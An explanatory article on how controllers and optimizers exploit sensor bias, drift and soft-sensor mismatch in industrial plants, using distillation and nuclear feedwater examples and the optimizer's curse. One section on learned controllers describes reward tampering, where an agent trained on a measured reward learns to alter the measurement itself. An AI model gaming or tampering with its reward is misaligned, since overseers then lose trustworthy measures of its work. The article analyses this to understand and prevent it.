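# How optimizers and learned controllers exploit sensor drift and measurement error in physical systems

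## How controllers depend on sensors, and how sensors go wrong

Industrial plants, vehicles and robots depend on feedback. An instrument measures some quantity, and a controller compares the reading with a target and acts to close the gap. When the reading is wrong, actions that improve it can leave the real process no better, or make it worse. Process engineers meet this problem in plants where instruments foul and models become outdated. Machine learning researchers meet a related problem when software that learns from a score finds ways to raise the score without doing anything useful. The two groups use different terms and seldom respond to each other's work, but a single distillation column can illustrate most of what their problems have in common.

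### One loop in a distillation column

A distillation column separates liquids by boiling point. In *Practical Process Control Part 14*, the process-control consultant Myke King describes one that separates propane from butane. The butane leaves at the bottom, and its specification allows 5% propane. Gas chromatographs can measure that propane directly, but Joseph (1999) notes in *A Tutorial on Inferential Control and its Applications* that they are expensive, hard to keep calibrated, and slow, because each sample has to pass through a purged line and a heater. A thermometer is cheap and quick. At a steady pressure, the mixture's boiling point depends on its composition, so the temperature on one of the column's trays (the plates where vapour and liquid meet) indicates how much propane remains. In King's column, at 12 barg (12 bar above atmospheric pressure), 84.4°C corresponds to 5% propane.

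The control loop is the cycle of measuring, comparing and acting. Its target, the setpoint, is 84.4°C here, and the controller holds the tray at that temperature by changing the heat supplied to the base of the column. Plants usually stack such loops. *PID is the future of Advanced Control* (Skogestad, 2026) gives a distillation example in which a composition controller adjusts the setpoint of a temperature controller, which adjusts the setpoint of a flow controller, which moves a valve. The three loops have response times of about 25 minutes, 150 seconds and 15 seconds, respectively.

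An optimizer sits above the control loops. It is any procedure, human-designed or learned, that chooses actions or setpoints to improve a measured or predicted score. Large plants often use real-time optimization, which repeatedly computes the most profitable operating point from a model and recent measurements. Skogestad (2022) gives this layer a time scale of an hour, compared with minutes for the supervisory layer below it and seconds for the basic controllers.

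The rule that 84.4°C means 5% propane is a simple soft sensor, or inferential, which is a model that estimates a hard-to-measure quantity from easily measured ones. This rule holds only at 12 barg, but an optimizer may change the pressure, since lower pressure saves energy and higher pressure relaxes a limit on the condenser, which may let the plant process more feed. By King's figures, if the pressure falls to 11 barg and the tray stays at 84.4°C, the butane contains only 2.4% propane. The temperature loop shows no error, yet the column is using extra heat to make the butane purer than required. Getting back to 5% would take a setpoint of 80.5°C. If the pressure rises instead, the butane contains too much propane and goes off specification while the temperature stays on target. King's remedy is to correct the temperature for pressure, by 3.9°C per bar, before the controller uses it. That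 works because engineers know about this dependence and measure the pressure, but many other dependences are unknown or involve quantities that nobody measures.

### Three kinds of error

Let *m* be the measurement, *y* the true value and *b* the error, so that *m = y + b*. A working controller brings *m* to the setpoint *s*, so the true value settles at *y = s − b*, which is off target by *b* even though the reading matches the setpoint. In the column at 11 barg, the estimate is 5% and the true value is 2.4%, so *b* is 2.6 percentage points. Random scatter in *b* tends to average out, but the systematic part, called bias, does not.

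A sensor can have a constant bias, for example because it was calibrated under different conditions from those in which it is used. Many plants measure flow with a venturi, a narrowed piece of pipe in which a larger pressure drop indicates a larger flow. According to Nuclear Engineering International, laboratories calibrate venturis in nearly perfect flow, which plants often fail to reproduce when they install them. Constant errors are easy to miss because the readings agree with one another. King's *Practical Process Control Part 21* explains this by distinguishing precision from accuracy: a measurement that is always wrong by the same amount is perfectly precise but inaccurate.

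Drift is a bias that changes over time. JCGM's *4.21 instrumental drift*, part of the official vocabulary of metrology, restricts the term to changes in the instrument itself. Plant engineers use it more broadly. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (Zong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes soft-sensor estimates that drift from the real process after maintenance, sensor drift, or a change in feedstock or control policy. The broad sense is more useful for control because the controller receives a wrong number whether or not the instrument itself has changed.

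At unit 3 of the Ringhals nuclear power plant in Sweden, magnetite, an iron oxide, builds up inside the venturis that measure the feedwater flow, and the meters come to read about 1% high. Hedberg and Nilsson (2011) explain in *Venturi Fouling and What Can Cause an Overestimate of the Flow Rate* that operators respond by cutting the real flow to hold the false reading steady, so the plant loses power output. The deposit looked too thin to explain so large an error. In their flow simulations, only ripples that the water shapes in the deposit were enough to cause it. The simulated reading was 0.8% high with ripples in both the pipe and the meter, 1.1% high with ripples in the meter alone, and 1.2% low with ripples in the pipe alone. Cleaning only the meter could therefore replace one error with another of the opposite sign.

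The process can also change while the instruments still work correctly. In a hydrotreater, a refinery reactor that removes sulfur from diesel, the catalyst loses activity over months, so a given temperature no longer indicates the same product quality. In *Practical Process Control Part 23*, King suggests feeding the soft sensor a running total of the material processed since the catalyst was fresh, which should remove most of the need for correction.

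The remaining kind of error depends on what the controller does. King's pressure effect is an example whenever an optimizer changes the pressure. Another comes from the Darlington nuclear station in Ontario, where engineers use an ultrasonic meter to check the plant's less accurate flow nozzles. The meter calculates flow from the time eddies in the water take to pass between two sets of probes and a factor that depends on how the flow is distributed across the pipe. Coppens, Gurevich and colleagues (2009), in *Investigation into Sensitivity of Darlington Boiler 2 Feedwater Flow Calibration Factor*, report sudden shifts of close to 1% in the calibration of one feedwater line, compared with a normal repeatability of 0.2%. They traced the shifts to the choice of control valve. Each line has two large valves, and switching from one to the other changes the flow pattern at the meter downstream.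 The station switches valves for maintenance, not to improve a reading, but the switch still changes the ultrasonic meter's error.

Changing how a process is run can reverse the relationship between a measurement and the quantity it stands for. *Distillation Control*, a 2018 conference paper, describes an industrial benzene tower in which a temperature difference was supposed to track impurity at the base. When the plant put more energy into the column, the relationship reversed. A control loop designed for the old relationship would then adjust the column in the wrong direction.

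### Fitting and recalibrating a soft sensor

To build a soft sensor, engineers pair past laboratory results with the temperatures, pressures and flows recorded when each sample was taken. They then use regression to find the coefficients that minimise the squared differences between predicted and measured quality. *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022) notes that process readings may arrive every few seconds but quality measurements perhaps only every 30 minutes, and advises putting a model into service only after it has matched several fresh sets of data. Even plentiful data can be uninformative, because operators work to keep the product on grade and the records therefore cluster around normal operation. In *Practical Process Control Part 20*, King shows a fitted line that deserves very little confidence once the tray temperature leaves that cluster. R², the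 usual measure of fit, can also mislead. King fits a line to three points and gets an R² of 0.75. Doubling the slope makes the predictions far worse than guessing the average each time, but R² stays the same because it measures only correlation. King's consultancy has audited installed soft sensors and suggests that owners would make more money if they switched off well over half of them.

Once the soft sensor is running, laboratory samples are used to correct it. The traditional method adds a bias term to the estimate and, after each sample, changes that term by a fraction *K* of the difference between the laboratory result and the estimate. King, in *Practical Process Control Part 22*, gives 0.35 as a typical *K* and calls the method flawed, because it copies the laboratory's random error into the estimate and multiplies the variance of the error by 1 + *K*². Consistent with this, Quelhas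 and Pinto find in *Soft Sensor Models* that correcting by the full difference removes the bias but doubles the variance. King prefers to add up the errors over successive samples. Random errors make the running total fluctuate around a constant level, whereas a bias gives it a slope, and the slope is the correction to apply. In King's example, six samples were enough to find the correction, by which time the traditional method would have made 92% of it. Either method also needs the correct sample time, but laboratory systems often record when the sample was due instead of when someone took it.

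This kind of recalibration shifts the whole estimate up or down. *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (2021) found that several soft sensors for a refinery cracking unit drifted away from the measurements when operating conditions changed, and concluded that a bias update would probably suffice. An error that depends on the controller's actions is harder to correct. Suppose engineers corrected the propane estimate fully at 11 barg by subtracting 2.6 points. If the optimizer then restored the pressure to 12 barg with the tray still at 84.4°C, the estimate would be 2.4% when the true value was 5%. Samples would eventually reveal the new error, but Zong and colleagues put the time needed for sampling, analysis and retraining at hours or days, and the control loop keeps acting on the estimate in the meantime. Many plants use soft sensors for automatic control.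 In *Soft sensors win hard jobs* (Chemical Processing, 2006), a product manager at Pavilion Technologies, a vendor, said that its customers had gone from using 20% of their soft sensors this way to using 80% in ten years.

### Learning from a measured reward

A learned controller is one whose behaviour engineers fitted to data or trained by reward. In training by reward, called reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) takes an action, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, so that actions leading to more total reward become more likely. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the reward function the agent's "only specification of the goal" and describes two ways to get it wrong in a simulated industrial plant. Even with perfect sensors, a reward that only penalises consumption and wear encourages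 the agent to do nothing, and one that only penalises distance from the setpoint encourages violent swings between extremes.

Sensor error enters when measurements supply the reward. For a simulated paper machine, *HOFLON* (2025) uses the following reward at each step *k*:

R(k) = α[−e(k) + exp(−e(k)/σ²)] + Δe(k) − λ‖Δu(k)‖²

Here *e* is the sum of the squared gaps between three paper properties and their setpoints, and Δ*e* is the reduction in *e* since the previous step. The last term penalises abrupt control moves, and α, σ and λ are constants. A simulator can supply the three properties exactly, but on a real machine each gap would be *s − m*, which equals *s − y − b*. Training would then favour any behaviour that shrinks that gap, whether by changing *y* or *b*.

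Most industrial projects train controllers on a simulator first, but sensor error can still affect the training because engineers tune the simulator to plant data. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) describes moving a learned controller from simulation to a real energy system, where it ran stably. During tuning, several simulator parameters had reached the limits of their permitted ranges, a sign of measurement errors or of a model that did not match the plant.

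The longest-running example is a learned controller on a butadiene purification column at an ENEOS Materials plant in Japan. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article sponsored by the supplier, Yokogawa, the controller was trained on a simulator, made recommendations that operators reviewed for six months, and then controlled the column directly within fixed limits for more than four years. Yokogawa (2023) reported 40% less steam use than under manual control. These are the companies' own accounts, and neither covers sensor drift, but they do show that a learned controller can run a working plant for years on ordinary instruments.

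### What exploitation means, and three explanations of it

A controller or optimizer exploits a measurement error when the measured score improves and the true score does not. It can do this without intending to, and without any part of the system representing the sensor. By this definition, the operators at Ringhals exploited their fouled meters, to their own disadvantage, because the reading stayed on target while the real flow moved away from it.

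Which sensor errors can be exploited depends on how the score is defined. If the aim is to make a quantity *y* as large as possible, a change of action changes the reading by Δ*m* = Δ*y* + Δ*b*, where *b* is the sensor error. A constant error cancels out and leaves the ranking of actions correct, so only an error that varies can be exploited. A constant error is enough when the aim is to hit a target *s*, because the best-scoring point is then *y = s − b* instead of *y = s*.

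There are three competing explanations for the harm. The wrong-instrument view is that the controller works as designed on a false reading, and any competent controller given that reading would do the same damage. The selection view is that an optimizer comparing many options by an imperfect estimate tends to pick options whose errors make them look better than they are, even if the estimate is right on average. The corruption view is that an agent trained on a measured reward can learn to alter the measurement itself, which researchers call reward tampering.

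The explanations differ first on whether optimization adds harm beyond drift. If the instrument is the whole problem, a stronger optimizer only reaches the wrong point faster and holds it more tightly. Under the selection explanation, a wider search finds larger errors even if the instruments never change. Under the corruption explanation, the agent itself causes some of the errors.

They also differ in how well a plant can be protected by validation, which means testing a model on data not used to fit it. Validation should work well against a wrong instrument until the instrument or the process changes. It works less well against selection if the test data come from normal operation and the optimizer chooses other conditions. It is weaker still against corruption, because data collected before the agent acts cannot contain errors that the agent has yet to cause.

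At steady state the reading equals the setpoint whatever the value of *b*, so the error cannot be detected from the controlled measurement alone. It might be detectable from valve positions, heat use or a second thermometer, provided that whatever disturbed the first reading has not disturbed them too. An independent reference would meet that condition, because its errors do not share a cause with those of the measurement being checked. At Darlington, however, even the meter used to check the others gave readings that changed with the choice of valve.

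## The view that a controller simply follows a wrong instrument

Process engineers usually blame such failures on the instruments rather than on optimization. In their view, instruments go out of calibration, soft sensors age, and a controller acts on whatever number it receives, so the cure is better instrumentation. King (2016) writes in *Process Control* that industry uses thousands of ineffective soft sensors. King's *How to lose money with inferential properties* makes a similar complaint through mock rules for driving a plant "further away from optimum operation". Friedman (2008) argues in *To b(ias) or not to b(ias)* that instruments go off calibration so readily that never correcting a soft sensor is wrong, but that correcting it after each day's laboratory result is just as bad.

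### Why the true value settles at *r − b*

Plant controllers usually include integral action, which means that they add up the gap between setpoint and measurement over time and keep moving the valve until the total stops changing. Control engineers often write the setpoint as *r*, for reference, instead of *s*. If *e = r − m* is the gap, the controller's output is

u(t) = K₁e(t) + K₂∫e(t)dt

where K₁ and K₂ are tuning constants. At steady state *u* is constant, and the integral can only stay constant if *e* is zero. The measurement therefore settles at *m = r*. Since *m = y + b*, the true value settles at *y = r − b*. This holds as long as the loop is stable, the valve has room to move, and the error changes slowly compared with the loop.

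Suppose the setpoint for an impurity is 2.0% and the soft sensor reads 0.3 points low, so that *b* = −0.3. The true impurity settles at 2.0 − (−0.3) = 2.3%. If the customer's limit is 2.0%, the product is off specification even though every reading is on target. If the sensor instead read 0.3 points high, the true impurity would settle at 1.7%, and the plant would pay for more purification than the customer requires.

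Neither tuning constant appears in the result. Desai, Parimi and Singh (2026), in *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding*, likewise point out that the tuning of a thermostat with integral action affects how the room temperature fluctuates, but not where it settles. Without integral action, the process settles at a weighted average of *r − b* and the value it would have reached with no control. Raising the controller's gain increases the weight on *r − b*, which brings the process closer to the wrong value.

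### King's performance index, and the trouble with R²

Before a soft sensor goes into a control loop, engineers need to know whether its errors are small enough for control to help. King's performance index compares the variance of the errors with the variance of the property itself:

φ = 1 − σ²(error) / σ²(property)

A perfect estimate scores 1. An estimate that always equals the average scores 0, because its errors vary as much as the property does. A negative score means that the errors vary more than the property and that switching the controller off would improve the product.

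Engineers usually justify a control project by assuming that it will halve the standard deviation of the property, and King derives the minimum score from this assumption. Even a perfect controller cannot remove variation caused by the soft sensor's errors, so the standard deviation of the errors must be no more than half that of the property, which gives φ = 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. Real controllers are imperfect, so King asks for something like 0.85 or 0.9.

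The index becomes misleading once the controller works. Suppose the impurity's standard deviation is 0.4 points before control and that of the soft sensor's errors is 0.2, so φ is 0.75. Control then halves the impurity's standard deviation to 0.2. The errors have not changed, but φ falls to 1 − 0.2²/0.2² = 0, which would normally mean that the soft sensor is worthless. King therefore calculates φ using the property's variance from before commissioning. φ then falls below 0.75 only if the errors grow.

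R² is a worse guide. King built a predictor of a technology company's share price that had an R² of 0.989, but it only repeated the previous day's price. It missed the large falls, including one in July 1998 when it predicted about $50 and the actual price was $30. Calculated over the latest 30 records at a time, φ turned negative five times, while R² never came near 0.

The King textbook also compares three imaginary soft sensors against 20 laboratory results. One reads three times the laboratory value, one reads the laboratory value with its sign reversed, and one reads 5 units too high. All three have an R² of 1. The tripled and reversed readings each have a φ of −3, and a controller using the reversed reading would push the process the wrong way. The reading that is 5 units too high has a perfect φ of 1.

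That perfect score is a weakness in the index, at least for this problem. The formula uses standard deviations, and a constant error has a standard deviation of zero. A soft sensor that always read 0.3 points low would score 1 while the controller held the product at 2.3%. King accepts this because a single correction would fix the reading. However, the published calculations are inconsistent. For the line with double its proper slope, King's article on validation gives φ as −2.57, a value that reflects the average error as well as the scatter, while the textbook formula gives 0 for the same three points.

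Another of King's checks does respond to bias. Engineers compare the soft sensor with a daily laboratory result and count the days on which the error is within 1.96 times the standard deviation found during development. Over a year, a healthy soft sensor should pass on 338 to 354 days. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, a constant bias of 0.3 points would reduce the expected number of passing days to about 247.

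### When the model stops matching the plant

A soft sensor can give wrong estimates even when every thermometer and flow meter that feeds it reads correctly. Engineers call the difference between a model and the real process plant-model mismatch. *Performance-Based Plant-Model-Mismatch Detection in Soft-Sensor Control Loops* (Zhai and Shardt, 2024) attributes it to changes in raw materials, catalyst activity, the surroundings or the operating conditions. The mismatch may be acceptable at first and then grow until the estimates are too poor to use.

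A one-input example shows what mismatch does to the error. Suppose a soft sensor estimates an impurity from a temperature *T* as *m = a₀ + a₁T*, but the process now follows *y = c₀ + c₁T*. The error is then

b = (a₀ − c₀) + (a₁ − c₁)T

The error is a fixed bias if only the constants differ, but it depends on the plant's operating temperature if the slopes differ. Suppose, for example, that the estimated and true impurity agree at 2.0%, but the estimate rises by 0.10 percentage points per degree and the true impurity by 0.15. The customer's limit is 2.5%, and the plant has always run at 2.0% to be safe. An optimizer then raises the setpoint to 2.5% to save energy. The controller lets the temperature rise by 5 degrees, which brings the estimate to 2.5% and the true impurity to 2.75%.

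Mismatch can also affect how a loop responds to disturbances. Zhai and Shardt define an index that is 0 when the model and the plant agree and approaches 1 as the loop nears instability. In *Performance Change Recovery in Soft-Sensor Control Loops*, they simulated three connected water tanks and gradually changed the soft sensor's model by about 25% over 4,000 seconds. Performance became unacceptable at about the time the change ended. So, at least in simulation, a loop can appear to work adequately while most of a large mismatch develops.

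### Fitting a soft sensor to data recorded under feedback

Some soft sensors have the wrong slopes from the start because of how the plant was running when engineers collected the data. Box and MacGregor (1974) warned in *The Analysis of Closed-Loop Dynamic-Stochastic Systems* that process data often come from plants running under feedback control, and that standard methods designed for data without feedback can then produce incorrect models.

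If a heater works hardest when the room is coldest, the records will show high heat alongside low temperatures, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that heating cools rooms. More generally, let *y* be a property and *u* the control action, both measured as departures from normal. Let *y = gu + d*, where *g* is the true effect of the action and *d* is an unrecorded disturbance, such as a change in the feed. A simple feedback controller sets *u = −ky*, so every record satisfies *y = −u/k*, whatever the value of *g*. For the feedback to oppose disturbances, *k* must have the same sign as *g*, so the slope in the data has the opposite sign to the true effect. With *g* = 0.5 and *k* = 4, least squares would give a slope of −0.25 and a perfect fit.

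This soft sensor would predict well as long as the old controller kept running the plant. Box (1996), in *Quality Quandaries*, notes that a regression on routine data may be useful for prediction and still be totally misleading about causes. If engineers used the estimate for control, a controller that relied on the slope of −0.25 would reduce *u* to raise *y*, and *y* would fall. New data collected under the old controller would not reveal the mistake, because they would fit the same line.

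The usual remedy is to disturb the process on purpose. Desai and colleagues show that a least-squares fit to records made under feedback can reverse the apparent direction of an effect, and that an independent test signal can recover the true one. In the example, let engineers add a random signal *w* to the control action, so that *u = −ky + w*. The least-squares slope becomes

(gσ²(w) − kσ²(d)) / (σ²(w) + k²σ²(d))

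With the same values of *g* and *k*, this is positive only if the variance of the test signal is more than eight times that of the disturbance. Few plants would tolerate so much deliberate disruption. A better calculation, which needs a much smaller signal, divides the covariance of *y* and *w* by the covariance of *u* and *w*. This gives *g* if there are enough data, because *w* is uncorrelated with *d*.

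Real soft sensors have several inputs, and feedback links these to one another too. King plots steam to the base of a distillation column against reflux, the liquid returned to the top. Operators can in principle set the two independently, but they are correlated in the records (R² = 0.814) because a large increase in steam causes trouble unless reflux also rises. *Causal feature selection framework for stable soft sensor modeling* (2026) warns against choosing inputs by correlation, because process variables depend on one another and feedback loops add delays between them. King is less worried, and reports that least squares gives good results unless one input is an exact copy of another. King's main concern is that routine data cover a narrow range. King therefore recommends test runs that move the plant in stages across a wide range, and suggests that 5 to 10 well-scattered points can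 be enough for a reliable soft sensor.

### How fast deployed soft sensors degrade

Degradation is an old complaint. *Virtual Sensing Technology in Process Industries* (Kano and Fujiwara, 2013) reported an industrial survey in which changes in process characteristics and operating conditions ranked first among practical problems. Recent work confirms that accuracy declines after deployment, but gives only indirect evidence of how fast.

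*Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) gives daily or weekly retraining as an example of common practice when a process drifts slowly. Such a schedule suggests that engineers don't expect a model to last for years, though it is a rule of thumb and not a measured rate of decay. In *Improving Soft Sensor Reliability in the Mining Industry Using Incremental Learning*, Mota, Matos and colleagues (2025) consider regular manual retraining often unfeasible. They studied a soft sensor that estimates the mass flow of ore in a crushing circuit. Using operating data from the circuit, they found that models that kept learning from new data were more accurate over the long term.

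*Statistical Study of Sensor Data and Investigation of ML-based Calibration Algorithms* (2025) trained models to correct field readings from cheap carbon dioxide sensors at Cape Point, then tested them on later data, from March to October 2023. The corrections had become less accurate, but the corrected readings were still much better than the raw ones. The sensors only monitored air and did not control anything, so the result concerns drift alone.

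*BALLAST* (2026) found in simulation that a 10% loss of equipment performance raised a process model's tracking error by 85%, from 0.048 to 0.089, and that the model needed retraining once the loss exceeded about 15%. The model represented a whole process and was not a soft sensor, but the result suggests that modest wear can cause a disproportionate loss of accuracy. Zong and colleagues corrected soft sensors without retraining them. On data from a mineral-thickening process and a penicillin fermentation benchmark, their corrections cut the average error by more than 20% when conditions had shifted substantially, so at least that much of the error was avoidable.

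None of these works reports how quickly a soft sensor lost accuracy while controlling a working plant. A single rate may not exist, since a change of feed or a maintenance shutdown can make a model wrong overnight, while catalyst ageing takes months. Slow changes are also easy to miss. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) notes that checks based on prediction error may detect drift late, because the error may grow only after the process has changed.

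Frequent retraining has its own risks. Zhai and Shardt point out that updating a soft sensor with bad data makes it worse, and that updates typically use a narrower range of data than the original fit. Retraining also runs into the problem that Box and MacGregor described. Once a soft sensor controls the plant, all new data are collected under feedback, so retraining can replace a model's correct slopes with wrong ones.

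### Errors that depend on the operating point

The equation *y = r − b* fully explains the harm from a fixed bias. It fits Ringhals, where the meters read about 1% high and human operators kept the real flow correspondingly low. It also supports the engineers' claim that the controller is not at fault, since any controller with integral action would settle at the same value.

If the error depends on the operating point *x*, the equation becomes *y = r − b(x)*. It is still correct, but it no longer predicts the harm, because it does not determine which *x* the optimizer will choose. In the example with unequal slopes, the soft sensor had no error at 2.0%, where the plant had always run and where laboratory samples would have matched its readings. The error of 0.25 points appeared when the optimizer raised the setpoint. The thermometer was accurate throughout, so calibrating it would not have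 helped.

Engineers have a good reply, which is that an error of this kind is a modelling fault and that they know how to fix it. King's pressure correction for tray temperatures is one such fix. King describes others:

- Using the ratio of a flow to the feed rate, instead of the flow alone, makes an estimate largely immune to changes in feed rate.
- Predicting the logarithm of an impurity straightens out the strongly curved behaviour of high-purity columns, and rules out negative estimates.
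- In a hydrotreater, a weighted average of the inlet and outlet temperatures allows for the extra heat that some feeds release as they react.

King also wants an experienced chemical engineer to check that each input belongs in the model and that its coefficient has a sensible sign. This would catch many of the reversed slopes that feedback can produce, but it takes judgement because a surprising sign is sometimes right. In one of King's examples, a soft sensor estimates the butane left in propane from the temperatures on two nearby trays. The temperatures rise and fall together except in two records, which a statistician might discard as outliers. With both temperatures in the regression, one has a negative coefficient, which looks wrong but is valid because the difference between the temperatures measures how well the column is separating the two products. Discarding valid outliers can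 make a soft sensor fail when conditions move away from normal, which is when it is most needed.

These remedies work when engineers know what the error depends on and can measure it. At Darlington, they discovered only after the calibration had shifted that the choice of valve mattered. Test runs help uncover such effects, but King concedes that they may not cover every operating scenario, because a plant may not process all its types of feed during the tests.

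Engineers also cannot protect themselves by including every variable that might matter. King shows that adding inputs always appears to improve the fit, even when the inputs are random numbers. A regression with half as many random inputs as records gets about halfway to a perfect fit. King says effective soft sensors typically have one to three inputs. A model that simple leaves out many things that could affect the error. Leaving them out may do little harm while the plant runs as it did when engineers collected the data, but an optimizer makes money by moving the plant to better operating conditions.

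## The view that optimization selects measurement errors

Improving a plant's operating conditions means choosing among alternatives using estimates that contain errors. In the selection view, picking the alternative with the best score also tends to pick a favourable error. This requires no intent or learning, and it also applies when an engineer sorts a spreadsheet of candidate setpoints by predicted profit and takes the top row.

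### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in business decisions and gave it its name. Suppose an analyst estimates the true values μ of *n* options. Each estimate *V* is unbiased, so it would be right on average if the analyst repeated the work many times. The highest *V* still exceeds the true value of its option on average.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let *h* be the option with the highest estimate and *t* the option that is truly best. Then

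V(h) − μ(h) ≥ V(h) − μ(t) ≥ V(t) − μ(t)

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than *t*, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than *h*. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimate of *t* is unbiased, so the overestimate on the left averages at least zero.

Its size is easiest to calculate when all the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The overestimate is then the average of the largest of *n* random draws, for which *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a formula that reduces to

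n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

where φ is the normal density and Φ its cumulative probability. Smith and Winkler's figures are 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. For 100 options the answer is 2.51, which is half the average distance of 5.015 between the largest and smallest draws in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*. If estimates of daily profit have errors with a standard deviation of $1,000, the best-looking of ten equal setpoints will seem $1,540 better than it is, and the best-looking of 100 will seem $2,510 better.

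The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, but a mistake in the simulation made the curse fade too quickly in the published figures. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raises the overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54 when neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, and from 0.05 to 0.21 when they are two apart. The chance of picking the best option is 73% in the first case and 92% in the second.

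*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the winner's overestimate, which is the gap between its estimated and true value, from regret, which is the value the decision-maker loses by not choosing the best option. When all the options are equally good, the overestimate is large but the regret is zero. When the options are one standard deviation apart, the choice is wrong 27% of the time, so the average regret is at least 0.27 standard deviations.

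Even so, choosing by a noisy score usually beats choosing at random. Suppose true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The share of the score's variance that reflects true quality, which Arbuzov (2026) calls reliability in *Decision System Engineering*, is then one half. The best-looking of ten options will score 2.18 above the average option, and half of that apparent advantage, 1.09, will be real, so the option is still a good choice even though it will fall short of its score.

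An optimizer is more likely to choose the wrong option when some options have larger errors than others. By Arbuzov's reasoning, if an accurately measured option competes with nine noisy ones of equal value, it ranks first only when all nine errors are unfavourable, or about once in 512 contests. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example in which one box is accurately labelled as holding 50 gold coins. Nine others hold 45 each, but dice rolls have altered their labels, which range from 36 to 60. Anyone who takes the box labelled 60 gets 45 coins instead of 50. An optimizer that chooses the highest estimate in the same way will tend to favour operating conditions that its model predicts badly.

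### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the analyst knew beforehand. Suppose that, before the analysis, true values have an average of μ₀ and a variance of τ², and that the estimate's error has a variance of σ². If both are normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

μ₀ + λ(V − μ₀), where λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The multiplier λ is Arbuzov's reliability. The correction barely changes an accurate estimate but moves a noisy one most of the way to the prior average. The analyst then chooses the option with the highest corrected estimate.

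Suppose past setpoint changes at a plant gained nothing on average, with a standard deviation of $2,000 a day. Engineers estimate that change A will gain $3,000 a day, with a standard error of $1,000, and that change B will gain $6,000, with a standard error of $4,000. For A, λ is 0.8 and the corrected gain is $2,400. For B, λ is 0.2 and the corrected gain is $1,200, so A is the better choice. If the standard errors were equal, both estimates would shrink in the same proportion and B would stay ahead, but its corrected gain would still be below $6,000.

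This removes the curse because the corrected figure is the expected true value given all the estimates. The choice depends only on those estimates, so choosing adds no bias. But the calculation depends on the prior, and Ben-Haim asks where the analyst is supposed to get one. The analyst can infer it from the spread of the estimates, since their variance should be about τ² + σ². This is a form of hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which Smith and Winkler and a similar paper a year later both used, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog.

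Companies that run many experiments have enough data to make such corrections routine. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports that a shrinkage method reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. Other corrections need no prior, such as the confidence intervals for winning options in *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019).

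Ben-Haim's alternative is to set a minimum acceptable result and choose the option whose estimate can be too high by the most standard errors while the true result still meets that minimum. With a minimum of $1,000 a day, A's estimate can be too high by 2 standard errors and B's by only 1.25, so the method again favors A. With a minimum of $2,500, the margins are 0.5 for A and 0.875 for B, so it favors B. The method requires choosing a minimum instead of a prior.

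### An error that changes with the setting

The optimizer's curse, as Smith and Winkler describe it, comes from random errors in the estimated values of a list of options. Industrial plants usually adjust temperatures and pressures continuously instead of choosing from a list, and in that setting a systematic error can mislead an optimizer even without random error.

Let *d* be the distance of a setting from the true optimum, and suppose that true performance falls by (k/2)d² as the setting moves away. The constant *k* measures how sharply the optimum is curved. Let the measurement error be b₀ + sd, a fixed part plus a part that rises with slope *s*. If performance at the optimum is y₀, the measured score is

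m = y₀ + b₀ + sd − (k/2)d²

The optimizer stops where the slope of this score is zero, which means s − kd = 0, or d = s/k. Between the true optimum and this point, the error rises by s²/k and true performance falls by s²/(2k). The reported gain is the difference, s²/(2k), which equals the true loss. With k = 2 and s = 0.4, the optimizer moves 0.2 away from the true optimum, the score rises by 0.04, and true performance falls by 0.04.

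Even with the measurement error, the optimizer cuts the loss from 1.0 to 0.04 for a plant that started one unit from its optimum. Optimization increases the loss only if the plant was already within s/k of the true optimum, or 0.2 in the example, so a given error is more likely to make optimization harmful in a well-run plant than in a badly run one.

The loss grows with the square of the slope, so doubling *s* quadruples it. It also grows as the optimum becomes flatter, because the same false slope then moves the optimizer further. If *k* were 0.5 instead of 2, the optimizer would move 0.8 and lose 0.16. Losses add up across settings that do not affect one another, so ten settings like the one in the first example would lose a total of 0.4.

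An error that curves upwards can do far more damage. If the error gains a term (c/2)d², the optimizer stops at d = s/(k − c). With k = 2, s = 0.4 and c = 1.5, it stops 0.8 from the optimum, where the true score is 0.64 lower and the measured score is only 0.16 higher. Once *c* reaches *k*, the measured score has no peak, and the optimizer keeps going until it meets a limit.

The fixed part b₀ does not appear in these results because a constant bias in the score does not move an unconstrained optimum. A constant bias in one instrument can move it, because the score may turn that bias into an error that varies. Suppose a plant maximizes output per unit of fuel, and the fuel meter always reads 2 units low. At low load the plant makes 5 units of product from 10 of fuel, and at high load it makes 11 from 20. High load is more efficient, at 0.55 against 0.50. But the meter shows 8 and 18 units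 of fuel, so the measured efficiencies are 0.625 at low load and 0.61 at high load, and the optimizer wrongly picks low load.

### Correcting the slope in real-time optimization

Process engineers reached similar conclusions from work on plant-model mismatch. Traditional real-time optimization refits the model to recent measurements and then optimizes again. This can converge to a point other than the plant's best operating point, because a model can match the measurements and still have the wrong slopes. *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization* (Marchetti, François and colleagues, 2016) reviews a method that keeps the model unchanged and corrects the optimization problem instead. For the cost, only the slope needs correcting, because adding a constant to the predicted cost does not change the solution. *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization*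 (del Rio Chanona, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) therefore omits the constant.

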